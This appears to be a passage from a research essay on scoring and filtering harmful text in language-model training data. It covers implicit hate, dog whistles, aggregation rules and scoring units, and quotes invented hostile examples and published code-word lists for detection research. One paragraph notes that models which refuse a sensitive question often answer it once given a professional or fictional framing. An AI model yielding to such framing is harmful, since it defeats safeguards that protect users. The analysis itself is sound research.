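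*SHARD* (2026), a paper on safety training, describes a chat model that was asked how to get away with murder in the plot of a mystery novel. Before the safety training, the model listed devices such as red herrings and unreliable narrators. Afterward, it gave vague advice about emotional resonance and responsible storytelling. The paper attributes this to the model having come to treat the word "murder" as a sign of danger. A scorer built on such a model might make the same mistake, though one example can't show how often.

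Large models may also judge famous books by reputation. In *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books*, Yu, Knox and Wang (2026) asked six models about 400 books by title. Half the books had been challenged, meaning that people had formally tried to restrict them in American schools or libraries. The models refused only 30 of 40,800 requests, but warnings were 8 to 15 percentage points more common for the challenged books. Answers mentioned sexual content for 78–97% of the challenged books and 38–51% of the others, while the researchers estimated that about 65% and 5% contain any. Part of the excess probably comes from the keyword search used to count mentions, which can include an answer that says a book has no sexual content. The models saw no text from the books, so the experiment doesn't test them as document harm scorers, but it suggests that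 a title in the text could affect a score.

Developers who filter sexual material mostly don't distinguish stories from other pages. C4's word list and the URL blocklists for adult sites remove erotic fiction along with pornographic advertising, and *Toxicity of the Commons* says that the developers of Gopher, a 2021 model, used Google's SafeSearch filter, which mainly targets pornography. Judging a story's attitude to sex would not help much, because consensual sex is not a harm that a story could endorse. The developer has to decide whether the model should be able to write erotica. Attitude matters more for violence. *Toxicity of the Commons* aims not to remove or edit literary texts for describing violence. Maini and colleagues' method would turn a crime novel that scored 5 into a dialogue in which an assistant refuses a request.

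### The case against sparing villains

A critic can reply that a model may learn the miller's speech without the author's attitude to it. A talented novelist gives the miller better arguments than the pamphleteer had, and the scene that discredits him may come two hundred pages later, too far from the speech for the model to connect them. On this view, training on many novels teaches a model to speak as a villain, whatever the novelists intended.

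The objection is right that villains' lines teach a model to write villains' lines, but it is unclear when the model will do so. In a novel, the setting, the other speakers and the quotation marks surround the miller's speech, so a model could learn to produce such speech only after a similar scene, and answer a question about local housing without drawing on it. But a user can write such a scene in two sentences. Yu and colleagues cite an evaluation of commercial models in which a model that refused a sensitive question often answered it when it was given a plausible professional framing, and a fictional framing might work the same way.

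Even if the critic is right, a developer could keep novels in the training data and mask the miller's lines but not the other characters' replies. The masking program would have to tell who is speaking, which is difficult in a first-person novel narrated by a murderer. Masking would also make the model worse at writing antagonists, which would disappoint many people who ask chatbots for stories.

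Researchers could test the objection by training two models on the same novels, with the villains' lines masked for one of them. They would compare the models' answers to ordinary questions, their behaviour when a user sets up a scene, and the quality of their fiction. If the only difference were that the model trained with masking wrote worse fiction, masking would have a drawback and no benefit. Stories about AI systems that misbehave would need a separate test, because a model that has learned it is an AI system might treat such a character as a description of itself.

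## Endorsement that uses no harmful words

In implicit endorsement, a writer conveys support for harm through code words, euphemism, insinuation or selection, without openly harmful words. The friendly letter to all households is an example. Its writer politely proposes that nobody sell the families bread or firewood, and he looks forward to having the lane "to ourselves" again by spring, but he never says that the families should leave. The letter is harder to score than the village novel, where the miller says what he wants and a scorer can find the line and ask whose opinion it expresses. A scorer that passes the letter produces a false negative, the opposite of the error that removes rebuttals and clinic leaflets.

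### What a text says and what it conveys

The philosopher Paul Grice gave the standard account of this gap in lectures at Harvard in 1967. He used the term "implicature" for a meaning that speakers convey without saying it. Hearers work it out by assuming that the speaker is cooperating, for instance by keeping to the point and giving enough information. In Grice's best-known example, a teacher writing a reference for a philosophy post says only that the candidate's English is excellent and his attendance regular. The teacher must know that the post requires more than this, so readers conclude that the candidate is bad at philosophy.

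Grice noted that speakers can cancel an implicature. The teacher could add "and he is a fine philosopher too" without contradicting himself. The pamphleteer would contradict himself if he wrote "They should be driven out of the village" and added that he wants them to stay. For the same reason, if somebody challenges the letter writer about the lane, he can deny the implication and answer that he was only thinking of warmer evenings.

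Writers have several ways to create the gap, shown here with invented examples.

| Device | Example | What readers gather | The writer's denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code word | "Guests should know when to leave." | The families should go. | He meant people staying at the inn. |
| Euphemism | "The council should help the families relocate before winter." | The council should expel them. | He was offering help. |
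| Insinuating question | "Has anyone counted the fires since they came?" | The families start fires. | He was only asking. |
| Selective true reporting | A newsletter lists every theft by the families and no others. | The families are thieves. | Every item is true. |
| Irony | "How lucky we are in our neighbours. My last chicken agrees." | The families steal chickens. | He praised them. |
| Quotation without comment | The newsletter reprints the pamphlet under "Readers' letters". | The editor agrees with it. | He prints all letters. |

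The selective newsletter is the hardest of these to score, because no sentence in it is false or hostile. Its message comes from the thefts it omits, and a program can't detect those omissions from the newsletter alone.

Dog whistles are words with a coded meaning that only part of the audience understands. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "we need to end the cosmopolitan experiment", in which "cosmopolitan" means "worldly" to most people and "Jewish" to some antisemites. Grice's theory fits dog whistles poorly because he assumed that speakers want their hearers to recognise what they mean, while speakers who use dog whistles have to hide the coded meaning from most of their hearers.

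A writer can also endorse harm without coded language, by making an argument and leaving its hostile conclusion unstated. *SoftHateBench* (Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz, 2026) describes texts that state a shared value ("Groups that increase crime harm the community") and a claim about a group ("They increase crime in our town"). Readers supply the rule that a community should control whatever harms it, and conclude for themselves that the group should be expelled.

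### Tweets from American hate groups

To build the Implicit Hate Corpus, described in *Latent Hatred*, ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues (2021) collected 4.7 million tweets, dated 2015 to 2017, from the three most followed Twitter accounts in each of eight kinds of American hate group. They kept tweets with words typical of each kind of group, then discarded those that an older classifier or a word list marked as offensive. Crowd workers labelled a sample of the rest and found 4,909 tweets with implicit hate, 933 with explicit hate and 13,291 with neither. The ratio of implicit to explicit hate is weak evidence about hate groups in general, because the researchers had already removed most of the explicit kind.

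Three workers read each tweet, and all three agreed on only 45.6% of them. The researchers then sorted the implicit tweets into six classes: white grievance, incitement, claims of inferiority, irony, threats, and stereotypes and misinformation. Crowd workers agreed on these classes less than 30% of the time, so trained research assistants labeled the tweets instead. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.61 and later fell to 0.55.

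Perspective API separated implicit hate from harmless tweets with an F1 of 0.55. BERT, trained on the new labels, reached 0.70. BERT missed 36.3% of the incitement and 29.6% of the white grievance, but only 5.5% of the threats. The miss rate for threats is probably too low. The original sample contained only 57 threats, so the researchers used a classifier to find more and added posts from other collections. They acknowledge that tweets found by a classifier may be easier to classify.

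In 100 of the tweets that BERT missed, the most common difficulty (25%) was the way a tweet framed a person or group. The annotators counted the headline "three Muslims convicted" as implicit hate, but a newspaper could print the same words above an ordinary court report, and a classifier that learned to flag the headline would flag the report too. In another 19%, the message depended on an unstated connection, as in "I like him and he's white", which implies that the speaker likes him because he's white. Coded symbols accounted for 15%.

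### Statements written by GPT-3

Implicit hate is hard to collect because nobody can find it by searching for particular words. For *ToxiGen*, Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) therefore had GPT-3 write it. They gave the model subtly toxic or harmless example sentences about a group, and it generated similar ones. The dataset contains 274,186 statements about 13 groups, and 98.2% of them have no slurs or profanity. About half the statements about each group are harmless, so a classifier trained on the dataset can't use the group's name as a sign of hate.

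Hartvigsen and colleagues measured classifiers by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. HateBERT, a classifier for abusive language, started at 0.57 on the part of the dataset that people had checked and reached 0.96 after training on the rest. Its score on the Implicit Hate Corpus, which people wrote, rose only from 0.60 to 0.67, so much of what it learned may have been GPT-3's way of writing hateful sentences.

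The labels are also noisy, because each statement was labeled by the kind of example GPT-3 was given, and nobody checked most of the output. In a small test, annotators agreed with the label for 95.2% of the harmless statements but only 67.7% of the toxic ones. The version of HateBERT trained on ToxiGen missed most of the hateful statements in the pairs of statements and replies that Gligorić and colleagues tested.

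### A glossary of dog whistles

Mendelsohn and colleagues compiled 340 English dog whistles, mostly American, from research papers, journalism and online wikis. They asked GPT-3 what each one means, varying the prompt, and checked 5,760 answers by hand. GPT-3 gave the hidden meaning in 8.5% of answers when the prompt offered no help, and in 54.3% when the prompt defined a dog whistle and hinted that the meaning was secret. Across all prompts, it gave the hidden meaning in 56.0% of answers for terms from politics and public life but 29.4% for internet slang.

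In a second experiment, the researchers took 237 hateful sentence templates from HateCheck and filled the gap with a group's ordinary name, a slur or a dog whistle. Perspective gave the sentences with dog whistles the lowest toxicity scores. This is partly unavoidable, because a hateful sentence about "cosmopolitans" looks like an insult to well-travelled people, and a nine-word sentence may contain nothing to suggest otherwise.

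A list of known dog whistles goes out of date because a dog whistle stops working once it is exposed. Willie Horton was a Black prisoner who committed violent crimes while on leave, and George Bush's campaign used him in a television advertisement in 1988. In speeches to Congress, very conservative speakers were the first to use his name. After critics called the advertisement racist, more liberal speakers used it too, presumably to criticise the advertisement. A scorer with his name on its list would flag their speeches.

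Many code words are also ordinary words. *Silent Signals, Loud Impact* (2024) presents a large dataset for teaching models to tell the two uses apart. One example is "soy", which usually means the bean but which some people use to insult liberal men.

### Models of 2025 and 2026

*SoftHateBench* contains 4,745 hateful posts and three rewritten versions of each, produced with DeepSeek-V3.1. The first states a value and a claim politely, the second also replaces the group's name with a coded reference, and the third turns the argument into a casual post full of disclaimers. The table gives the percentage of posts that each model recognised as hateful. The last row gives the percentage of a 500-post sample in which a majority of three annotators could infer the hostility.

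| Judge | Original post | Polite argument | Coded group name | Casual post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 91.6 | 70.4 | 49.4 | 49.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 83.0 | 35.7 | 18.4 | 24.6 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 82.2 | 61.1 | 37.0 | 10.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 71.2 | 16.5 | 5.2 | 0.6 |
| HateRoBERTa | 68.9 | 12.3 | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| Annotators | – | 85.0 | 76.0 | 64.0 |

The models' drop is large, but the test exaggerates it. During generation, the researchers discarded arguments that a safety filter rejected, so the remaining ones had already passed a filter. In the last row, a model that recognised half of the casual posts was not far behind people, if people see no hostility in about a third of them.

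Su and colleagues then told three small models which intermediate conclusion the reader would draw. Qwen3-4B's recognition of the casual posts rose from 23.0% to 92.4%. The researchers conclude that the models can recognise hostility but fail to infer it. That is plausible, but supplying the conclusion makes the task much easier. A conclusion such as "they harm our community" is openly hostile, so the model no longer has to infer the hostility.

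Group jargon poses a different problem. In *IYKYK*, de Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025) collected 19.4 million posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, and Incels, a misogynistic one. Specialists in the groups' language marked which of 3,050 candidate words from each forum belonged to its private vocabulary. The best model, Llama 3.3 70B, identified the private words with an F1 of 0.80 for Incels and 0.64 for Stormfront. The Incels words are easier to identify partly because many share parts such as "-cel" and "-maxx". Without those words, the model's F1 for Incels fell to 0.71.

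Examples help a model work out what such words mean. Llama defined 44.7% of the Incels terms correctly when it had only a general definition of in-group language, and 90.3% when it also had ten posts containing the term. With ten posts, it defined 73.5% of the Stormfront terms correctly. Acronyms were especially hard, since context doesn't reveal that "KLASP" stands for a Ku Klux Klan motto. Wrong guesses can be serious, as when Llama explained "roping" as starting a romance in a post where it meant suicide. De Kock and colleagues point out that a developer who removes extremist forums from the training data may also make the next scorer worse at understanding these words.

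*Harm or Humor* (2026) tested larger models on harmful jokes in several media and in English and Arabic. GPT-5-Pro detected 73.8% of the explicit harm and 61.2% of the implicit harm. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on implicit harm, with 66.7%. The newer Gemini 3 Pro had a lower overall score, apparently because it was more lenient with ambiguous cases.

The tests suggest that general models have largely stopped missing familiar stereotypes that contain no slur, which was the simplest failure. Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) found in *Don't Go To Extremes* that even Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 did well on ToxiGen, where older classifiers had done little better than guessing. The remaining failures involve new coinages, meanings known only inside a group, and hostility toward people whom the text doesn't name. Models released in 2026 may be better at inference, but they can't infer a private meaning that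 neither the page nor their training data explains.

### Why no threshold corrects both errors

A developer whose scorer flags rebuttals but misses the friendly letter might try adjusting the threshold. Suppose a second edition of the pamphlet adds slurs, and the people who answer, judge and remember it all repeat the slurs. A classifier that relies on vocabulary might give these invented scores.

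| Document | Harmful? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Pamphlet, second edition | Yes | 0.95 |
| Rebuttal | No | 0.85 |
| Court judgment | No | 0.70 |
| Survivor's testimony | No | 0.55 |
| Friendly letter | Yes | 0.04 |
| Invitation to the harvest supper | No | 0.02 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags the pamphlet and three harmless documents, and misses the letter. Raising the threshold to 0.9 frees the harmless ones but does nothing about the letter. Lowering it to 0.03 catches the letter and flags the rebuttal, the judgment and the testimony again. If $s$ is a document's score and $t$ the threshold, the developer needs

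$$s(\text{letter}) > t \ge s(\text{rebuttal})$$

which is impossible, because the letter scores lower than the rebuttal. Rescaling the scores wouldn't help, since that keeps their order. A separate threshold for each subject wouldn't either, because both documents are about the same expulsion.

Sending doubtful cases to a language model, as *CuratorKIT* can, would fail here as well. None of these six documents scores within its example range of 0.1 to 0.5, so none would be sent to the language model and the classifier's errors would remain.

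Suppose the developer has a language model score the stance of every document, and it gives the rebuttal 0.10 and the letter 0.80. Maini and colleagues' rule of keeping the higher of two scores would catch the letter but still flag the rebuttal, whose vocabulary score is 0.85. Keeping the lower score would clear the rebuttal but miss the letter again. The developer can correct both errors only by letting the stance score overrule the vocabulary score, and the results then depend on how well the model judges stance.

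### Oversensitivity to the names of groups

Scorers that check for implied hate tend to flag harmless text. Zhang and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B, Mixtral 8x7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo on statements from three datasets of implicit hate, phrasing the question five ways. On the Implicit Hate Corpus, Mixtral's recall exceeded its precision by 20 to 50 percentage points, depending on the phrasing, meaning it labeled far too many tweets hateful. Llama 2 also labeled too many tweets hateful with most phrasings. GPT-3.5 was more balanced and sometimes missed implied hate instead.

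One harmless text in the data is the headline "vandals target black women Maryland home". It names a vulnerable group and a crime against it, and Zhang and colleagues attribute the errors to this combination. They found little oversensitivity on ToxiGen, where harmless statements tend to lack either the group or the sensitive subject. News reports often have both, so a good result on ToxiGen is weak evidence of how a scorer would treat them. BERT made a related error in ElSherief and colleagues' experiment, where it overreacted to the names of groups and also associated white grievance with any discussion of diversity.

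Measuring the models' confidence didn't help much. Zhang and colleagues compared three measures, and the values of all three clustered in a narrow range whether the dataset was easy or hard. On the Implicit Hate Corpus, the best measure gave a correct answer a higher value than a wrong one about two times in three. Mixtral's stated confidence did no better than chance. A developer who kept only the confident flags would therefore keep many of the wrong ones.

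These models are old, but the problem may remain. Kim and Lee (2025), in *Selective Demonstration Retrieval for Improved Implicit Hate Speech Detection*, still describe language models as overly sensitive to mentions of vulnerable groups while missing real hate. In de Kock and colleagues' tests, showing a model sample posts from an extremist forum generally raised its recall and lowered its precision, perhaps because the prompt said where the posts came from. *SoftHateBench* does not measure false positives, so GPT-5-mini may have beaten DeepSeek-V3.1 there because it infers better or because it labels more text hateful.

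### Reading between the lines of a whole corpus

Even a low false-positive rate produces many wrong flags in a large corpus. Suppose that one page in a thousand implicitly endorses a harm, and that a scorer catches 60% of these pages while wrongly flagging 5% of the others. In a million pages, it would flag 600 correctly and 49,950 wrongly, a precision of about 1.2%.

The wrong flags would probably affect some writers more than others. Mendelsohn and colleagues' glossary includes "goy", a Yiddish word for a non-Jewish person, because antisemites have adopted it, and "baby mama", which comes from African American English. C4's word list had already removed text in that dialect at several times the usual rate. Asking a scorer to look for hidden contempt in reclaimed words would make this worse, since it usually can't tell who is speaking. Mendelsohn and colleagues add that people use coded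 language to escape censorship and that marginalised groups use it for safety, so a detector of coded speech could remove these people's writing along with the propagandists'.

Lists of code words can include terms that also have ordinary uses. *Decoding Islamophobic Discourse* (2025) reports that extremists use "abdul" as a coded insult and recommends that platforms add such terms to their moderation. The paper also gives a benign use of the word, which is a common name. *How Do People Challenge Racial Stereotypes Online?* (2026) lists "secure the border", "cartel" and "high iq" among its dog whistles. Some people use these phrases to convey contempt for a group, but others use "secure the border" to say what border policy they want. If a developer filtered out every page containing that phrase, the corpus would lose pages from one side of an ordinary political argument.

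The objection is strongest in politics because disguised hostility and sincere proposals look so similar there. Su and colleagues found that hostility about politics and social class was the hardest for models to detect, since it often takes the form of a policy proposal. A scorer that flagged policy proposals more readily would catch more of this hostility but would also flag sincere proposals.

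A developer could limit this damage by requiring evidence from the page. The scorer would have to state the conclusion it predicts readers will draw, quote the sentences that lead there, and give no flag if a harmless reading explains them equally well. The rule wouldn't flag another villager who writes to all households opposing building on the common, which floods every winter, and says that she misses the quiet. It could still flag the friendly letter, which also complains about lost quiet, because a concern about noise doesn't explain asking neighbours to refuse to sell bread to particular families. The rule would miss a dog whistle on a page with no other sign of hostility, because nothing else there would support a hostile reading.

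## Sentence, passage or document: how the unit changes the label

The unit of scoring is the stretch of text that receives one score. It can be a token, a sentence, a passage or a document, and the same text can get a different label if the unit changes. Readers recognise the friendly letter as hostile only by connecting its wish for a quiet lane with its proposal about bread. A scorer that rates one sentence at a time can't make that connection, even if the same model would label the whole letter correctly.

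Developers also choose how much text the scorer processes at once and how much to remove when a score is high. Rathi and Radford's classifier processes blocks of up to 1,024 tokens but scores each token separately, so a developer can remove single words. A URL blocklist checks a few words of a page's address and removes the whole page.

### Aggregation rules

A developer who scores parts but removes whole documents needs an aggregation rule, a formula that combines the parts' scores into one document score. Suppose a document has $n$ parts with scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$, and let $s_{(1)}$ be the highest score, $s_{(2)}$ the next highest, and so on.

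| Rule | Formula | What raises the document's score |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | $\max_i s_i$ | One bad part |
| Mean | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i$ | A high general level |
| Share above a threshold $t$ | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[s_i > t]$ | Many flagged parts |
| Mean of the top $k$ | $\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} s_{(j)}$ | A few bad parts |

The term $\mathbf{1}[s_i > t]$ is 1 if the part's score exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise. The mean of the top $k$ equals the maximum if $k$ is 1 and the ordinary mean if $k$ is $n$, so a developer can compromise between the two by choosing a $k$ in between. If the parts differ in length, the developer should weight the mean by length; otherwise a three-word heading will count as much as a long paragraph.

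Word lists fit the same scheme, with the word as the unit. C4 removed any page that contained a listed word, which is equivalent to scoring each word 0 or 1 and taking the maximum. The strict filter of O'Brien and colleagues counts the listed terms and removes a document that contains two or more. The ROOTS corpus used a share, leaving out texts with a high proportion of pornographic vocabulary.

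### When one flag condemns a page

The maximum is the natural rule for a developer who wants to miss as little as possible, but it treats long pages harshly. Suppose that a classifier wrongly flags a harmless sentence with probability $f$, and that one flag condemns the page. If the errors are independent, the probability of losing a harmless page of $n$ sentences is

$$1 - (1 - f)^n$$

If $f$ is 0.5%, which would be very good for a classifier, the developer loses 9.5% of harmless 20-sentence pages and 63% of harmless 200-sentence pages.

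| Harmless page | Lost if one flag is enough | Lost if two flags are needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 sentences | 9.5% | 0.4% |
| 200 sentences | 63% | 26% |

Requiring two flags nearly solves the problem for short pages but not for long ones. Setting the threshold as a share of sentences adjusts for length. If the developer removes only pages with more than 5% of their sentences flagged, a 200-sentence page needs at least 11 flags to be removed, which would almost never happen by chance. But a long page with ten openly hateful sentences would also be kept.

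Real errors aren't independent, because the things that make a classifier flag harmless sentences, such as the name of a group, a medical term or an old spelling, recur throughout a page. Suppose that 5% of pages deal with a harm and that the classifier wrongly flags 8% of their sentences, but only 0.1% of the sentences on other pages. The average false-flag rate is still about 0.5%. If each page has 20 sentences and a single flag removes a page, the developer loses about 6% of all pages, compared with 9.5% in the first calculation. But the losses include 81% of the pages about harm, and requiring two flags would still remove 48% of them. Assuming that errors are independent therefore overestimates the total loss and greatly underestimates the loss of news, law and medicine.

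*What's In My Big Data?* (2023), an audit of training corpora, scored each sentence with a classifier trained on 200,000 examples from Wikipedia and Twitter, and counted a document as toxic if any of its sentences was. This flagged 5.75% of C4, while a word list flagged 0.01%. The audit suggests that the classifier may have found subtleties that C4's own word filter missed. Document length could also explain the result. Documents in C4 average about 430 tokens, or roughly 20 sentences, so a classifier that wrongly flagged three harmless sentences in a thousand would flag about 5.8% of documents even if none were toxic. The 5.75% figure is consistent with both explanations.

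### One endorsing paragraph in fifty

Averaging has the opposite weakness. If one paragraph endorses a harm and scores 0.9, and the other 49 score 0.02, the mean is

$$\frac{0.9 + 49 \times 0.02}{50} \approx 0.038$$

The maximum is 0.9. The table compares this page with two others, using invented scores from a classifier that rates each paragraph separately.

| Page of 50 paragraphs | Maximum | Mean | Share above 0.5 | Mean of the top five |
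|---|---|---|---|---|
| Village history with one paragraph praising the expulsion (0.9, the rest 0.02) | 0.90 | 0.038 | 2% | 0.20 |
| Village history with one paragraph quoting the pamphlet, which the next refutes (0.9, the rest 0.02) | 0.90 | 0.038 | 2% | 0.20 |
| Critical study that quotes the pamphlet throughout (ten paragraphs at 0.6, forty at 0.1) | 0.60 | 0.20 | 20% | 0.60 |

Every rule except the maximum ranks the critical study as worse than the history that praises the expulsion. The maximum gets that order right, but like every other rule, it gives the two histories the same score. No aggregation rule could separate them, because it would receive only the list of scores, and the two lists are identical. The histories differ in how the quotation relates to the paragraph after it, and the classifier lost that relation by scoring the quotation and the paragraph separately.

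The mean is also easy to manipulate. If the author adds another fifty paragraphs about the harvest, the first page's mean falls to 0.029, but added text can't lower a maximum.

Scoring a document by its highest-scoring passage works better for detecting instruction than endorsement, because one missed recipe can matter more than one missed pamphlet. A developer filtering for endorsement might accept missing a single endorsing paragraph in a long, otherwise neutral book if that means keeping a critical study that quotes such paragraphs.

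### Text the scorer never processes

Most classifiers accept a limited number of tokens. Developers can split a longer document into parts, or they can truncate it, scoring only the opening and applying the result to the rest. Truncation takes little compute and is often harmless, since the average C4 page fits into a 512-token window.

*Towards Safer Pretraining* compares two versions of the Longformer model behind HarmFormer. The version with a limit of 512 tokens had a precision of 0.86 and a recall of 0.79, and the version with a limit of 1,024 had 0.88 and 0.81. The comparison mixes long pages with short ones that both versions could process in full, so this small gain may understate the benefit on long pages. The results also provide little evidence about very long documents, since the 1,024-token version would process only 7% of a court judgment of 15,000 tokens.

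The opening of a long document is often a poor sample of the whole. An 80,000-word novel has roughly 107,000 tokens, so a scorer limited to the first 1,024 reads only about 1% of it and may stop before the miller speaks. Truncation can make the scorer miss an endorsement of harm or flag a text that doesn't endorse it. If the neighbour's rebuttal ends by urging readers to wait at the school gate, a scorer that stops earlier passes it. If the historian prints the pamphlet first and adds her note at the end, the scorer flags a scholarly edition as propaganda. A pamphleteer who knows the limit can avoid being flagged by opening with 800 words on the harvest, which fill the first 1,024 tokens.

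A document's score may reflect only part of its text. The toxicity classifier in *Apertus* uses an embedding of each document, a list of numbers that represents its content, from the model XLM-RoBERTa. That model normally accepts at most 512 tokens, so a long document's score depends on its first page or so unless a developer combines the embeddings of several pieces.

Scoring one window each from the beginning, middle and end is an improvement that takes little compute, but three windows of 512 tokens cover only about 10% of the 15,000-token judgment. They would probably detect a hateful attitude that runs through a whole text and miss a single page of instructions.

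### What each unit loses

Scoring sentences separately can cut a sentence off from its attribution or rebuttal. For example, a neighbour might write about a pamphlet: "The pamphlet makes one demand. They should be driven out of the village. I have read it twice and still can't find a reason." A sentence-level scorer gives the middle sentence the same score as it would in the pamphlet, because the attribution is in the sentence before it and the objection is in the sentence after.

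A passage usually keeps more of this context, but its boundaries can fall in unfortunate places. A window of 500 characters holds about 80 words, so a long quotation can fill one window and leave the rebuttal to the next. Overlapping windows don't help if the developer takes the maximum, since the window that isolates the quotation still has the highest score. A developer could instead give each sentence the lowest score of any window that contains it, then take the maximum over the sentences:

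$$\max_i \; \min_{w \ni i} \; s_w$$

Here $s_w$ is the score of window $w$, and $w \ni i$ means that the window contains sentence $i$. The formula scores each sentence in its most favourable surroundings. It would protect the rebuttal, but also a hateful sentence next to an innocent paragraph if the extra words merely diluted the score.

Scores alone make it hard to tell whether a scorer is using added context to interpret a harmful passage or whether the extra text is only diluting it, as in the court opinions that Henderson and colleagues scored with added context. Developers can test for dilution by scoring a hateful sentence in its real context and then in an equally long passage from a cookery book. If both lower the score by the same amount, the scorer isn't using the real context to interpret the sentence.

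A label for a whole document can miss one bad passage. For example, a reader may have posted a call to drive the families out under a newspaper's article on roof repairs, and the article's 900 harmless words can outweigh the comment's 30. The document's label may be correct, since the newspaper doesn't endorse the comment, but the comment still enters the training data.

A capable language model can avoid some of these losses by reading the whole page and labelling each paragraph separately. It can then mark the comment as incitement and the neighbour's quotation as rejected in context. The whole page must fit into the model's input, and over billions of pages this takes far more compute than a small classifier.

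### What removal leaves behind

Removing parts of a document can also change the meaning of what remains. Suppose the neighbour writes, "Did the families start the fires? Anyone who calls them filthy arsonist scum is lying." A filter that removes sentences containing insults deletes the second sentence and keeps the first. On its own, the question insinuates that the families did start the fires, so the filter has turned a rebuttal into something the pamphleteer could have written.

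If the filter deletes the claim instead, only the rebuttal remains. "That is a lie, and the fire brigade's report proves it" gives a model practice in denying something, but no information about what was false. Deleting an attribution can do more damage. If the filter removes "The pamphlet, a piece of filth, says this:" because it contains a listed word, the quotation that follows appears to be the neighbour's own opinion.

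A developer can reduce these effects by putting a marker where the removed words stood, which at least shows that something is missing, or by leaving the words in the text and masking them in the training loss. *Dolma* describes a toolkit in which the developer chooses a unit, a scoring method and a removal policy, such as deleting text or replacing it with a fixed string. It reports replacing email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses with markers on pages that had five or fewer, and removing pages that had more. Model performance did not differ between the two policies, as expected, because so few documents were affected. That result does not show what happens when the removed text is a sentence on which the rest of the page depends.

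Separating posts from a conversation has a similar effect, even when no text is deleted. Dolma compares three ways of turning Reddit threads into documents: each post on its own, comments joined into dialogues, and complete threads. Small models trained on separate posts did best on the benchmarks, possibly because the joined versions had artificial formatting, so the dataset uses separate posts. A reply that opposes a hateful comment therefore appears without that comment. Annotators of the Reddit data described earlier needed the thread for every counter-speech label they gave.

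### How real pipelines choose

Dolma's web text is the clearest case of sentence-level removal. Dolma ran two classifiers, one for hate and one for sexual content, on each sentence and deleted any sentence that scored above a threshold, without aggregating the scores. It compared two thresholds by training models of 1.2 billion parameters. A threshold of 0.4 removed 5.5–7.3% of the text, and 0.0004 removed 29.1–34.9%.

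The models trained with the very low threshold generally performed better, but the makers chose 0.4 because they needed more text. The better performance is weak evidence that removing more harmful text helps. Most sentences scored near 0 or near 1, so the low threshold removed some of the many sentences scored as harmless. The benchmarks measured general abilities, such as completing everyday scenes, and a model could improve at these because the filter happened to remove badly written text.

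If a filter deletes 6% of sentences at random, 71% of 20-sentence pages lose at least one. In practice the deletions cluster, so fewer pages lose any, but pages that quote or discuss hatred probably lose many. The Dolma paper describes a related risk. Removing repeated paragraphs could disrupt the analysis of content, so that step was left until last.

Taking the maximum score over passages is common when a classifier can't process a full page. *Towards Safer Pretraining* did this for Perspective API, the comment classifier it compared with its own prompt. It split each page into chunks of 500 characters and counted the page as toxic if any chunk scored above 0.4, a threshold chosen on separate data. Perspective still missed about half of the toxic pages, and taking the maximum can't help when a classifier doesn't recognise a subject in any chunk.

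Maini and colleagues split each text into chunks as long as their embedding classifier could process and kept the highest chunk score. They then took the higher of this score and a language model's score. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 2% of safe chunks and the language model wrongly flags 5% of safe pages. If all these errors were independent, the combined scorer would flag 14% of safe pages that have five chunks. This accumulation may partly explain why their combined scorer gave too many harmless pages a score above 0. *CuratorKIT* uses the highest of six toxicity ratings, which also gives a harmless text more than one chance to fail.

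The Apertus, Portuguese and Hindi projects of 2025 and 2026 treat the document as the unit throughout. Length seems to matter here too. In the Hindi corpus described in *Raising Bars, Not Parameters*, the 0.6% of documents set aside as toxic average about 3,100 tokens and contain 1.7% of all tokens, while the others average about 1,090. In the Portuguese corpus described in *Tucano 2 Cool*, the averages are closer, at about 1,030 tokens for toxic documents and 855 for the others. Long documents may have more chances to contain something toxic, but the differences could also arise if some kinds of toxic text, such as erotic stories, are longer than other pages.

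Removing whole documents discards the most text when the documents are books. In *The German Commons* (2025), a corpus of openly licensed German text, works in the public domain or under equivalent licences make up 36% of the documents but 74% of the tokens. Their average length is about five times that of the rest. Removing a book from such a corpus for one flagged page would discard a much larger share of its text than of its documents.

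*Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) avoids that loss by removing passages. The paper splits 150 books into passages of 500 to 800 tokens at sentence boundaries. It screens the passages from BookCorpus, a collection of online novels, for toxicity, but not those from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly older books. It deletes any screened passage that scores above a strict threshold, which amounts to 0.6% of passages.

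An 80,000-word novel has about 165 such passages, so a filter that removes 0.6% of passages would remove one on average. If one flagged passage excluded the whole book, and flags were random, about 63% of novels would be excluded. The paper claims that its filter doesn't restrict the stylistic diversity of the corpus, which is plausible for a loss of 0.6%. But the highest-scoring passage in a novel is likely to be a violent or sexual climax, and without it, later chapters may describe the consequences of an event that is missing from the text.

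Some pipelines check flagged documents a second time before removing them. O'Brien and colleagues tested this in the annealing stage, in which training continues on a smaller selection of data. The blocklist alone removed 9.36% of the annealing documents. When a ModernBERT classifier checked the documents that the blocklist had caught, the share removed fell to 4.96%. The second check therefore kept nearly half of the documents that the blocklist's two-term rule would have removed, though some of the classifier's decisions may have been wrong.

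| Pipeline | What receives one score | How the scores combine | What happens to flagged text |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Dolma* | Sentence | They don't | Deletion of the sentence |
| *What's In My Big Data?* | Sentence | One flag marks the document | None, since it is an audit |
| Perspective in *Towards Safer Pretraining* | 500 characters | Maximum | None, since it is a comparison |
| Maini and colleagues | Chunk, and text scored by a language model | Maximum over chunks, then over two scorers | Rewriting or tagging |
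| *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* | 500 to 800 tokens | They don't | Deletion of the passage |
| O'Brien and colleagues, strict filter | Word | Two matches | Deletion of the document |
| *Apertus* | Document | No parts | Deletion of the top 5% |
| Rathi and Radford | Token | They don't | Masking or replacement of the token |

### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Rathi and Radford tested the smallest unit. They wanted to limit models' knowledge of medicine, their stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while preserving knowledge of related subjects such as biology. They trained the models on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages.

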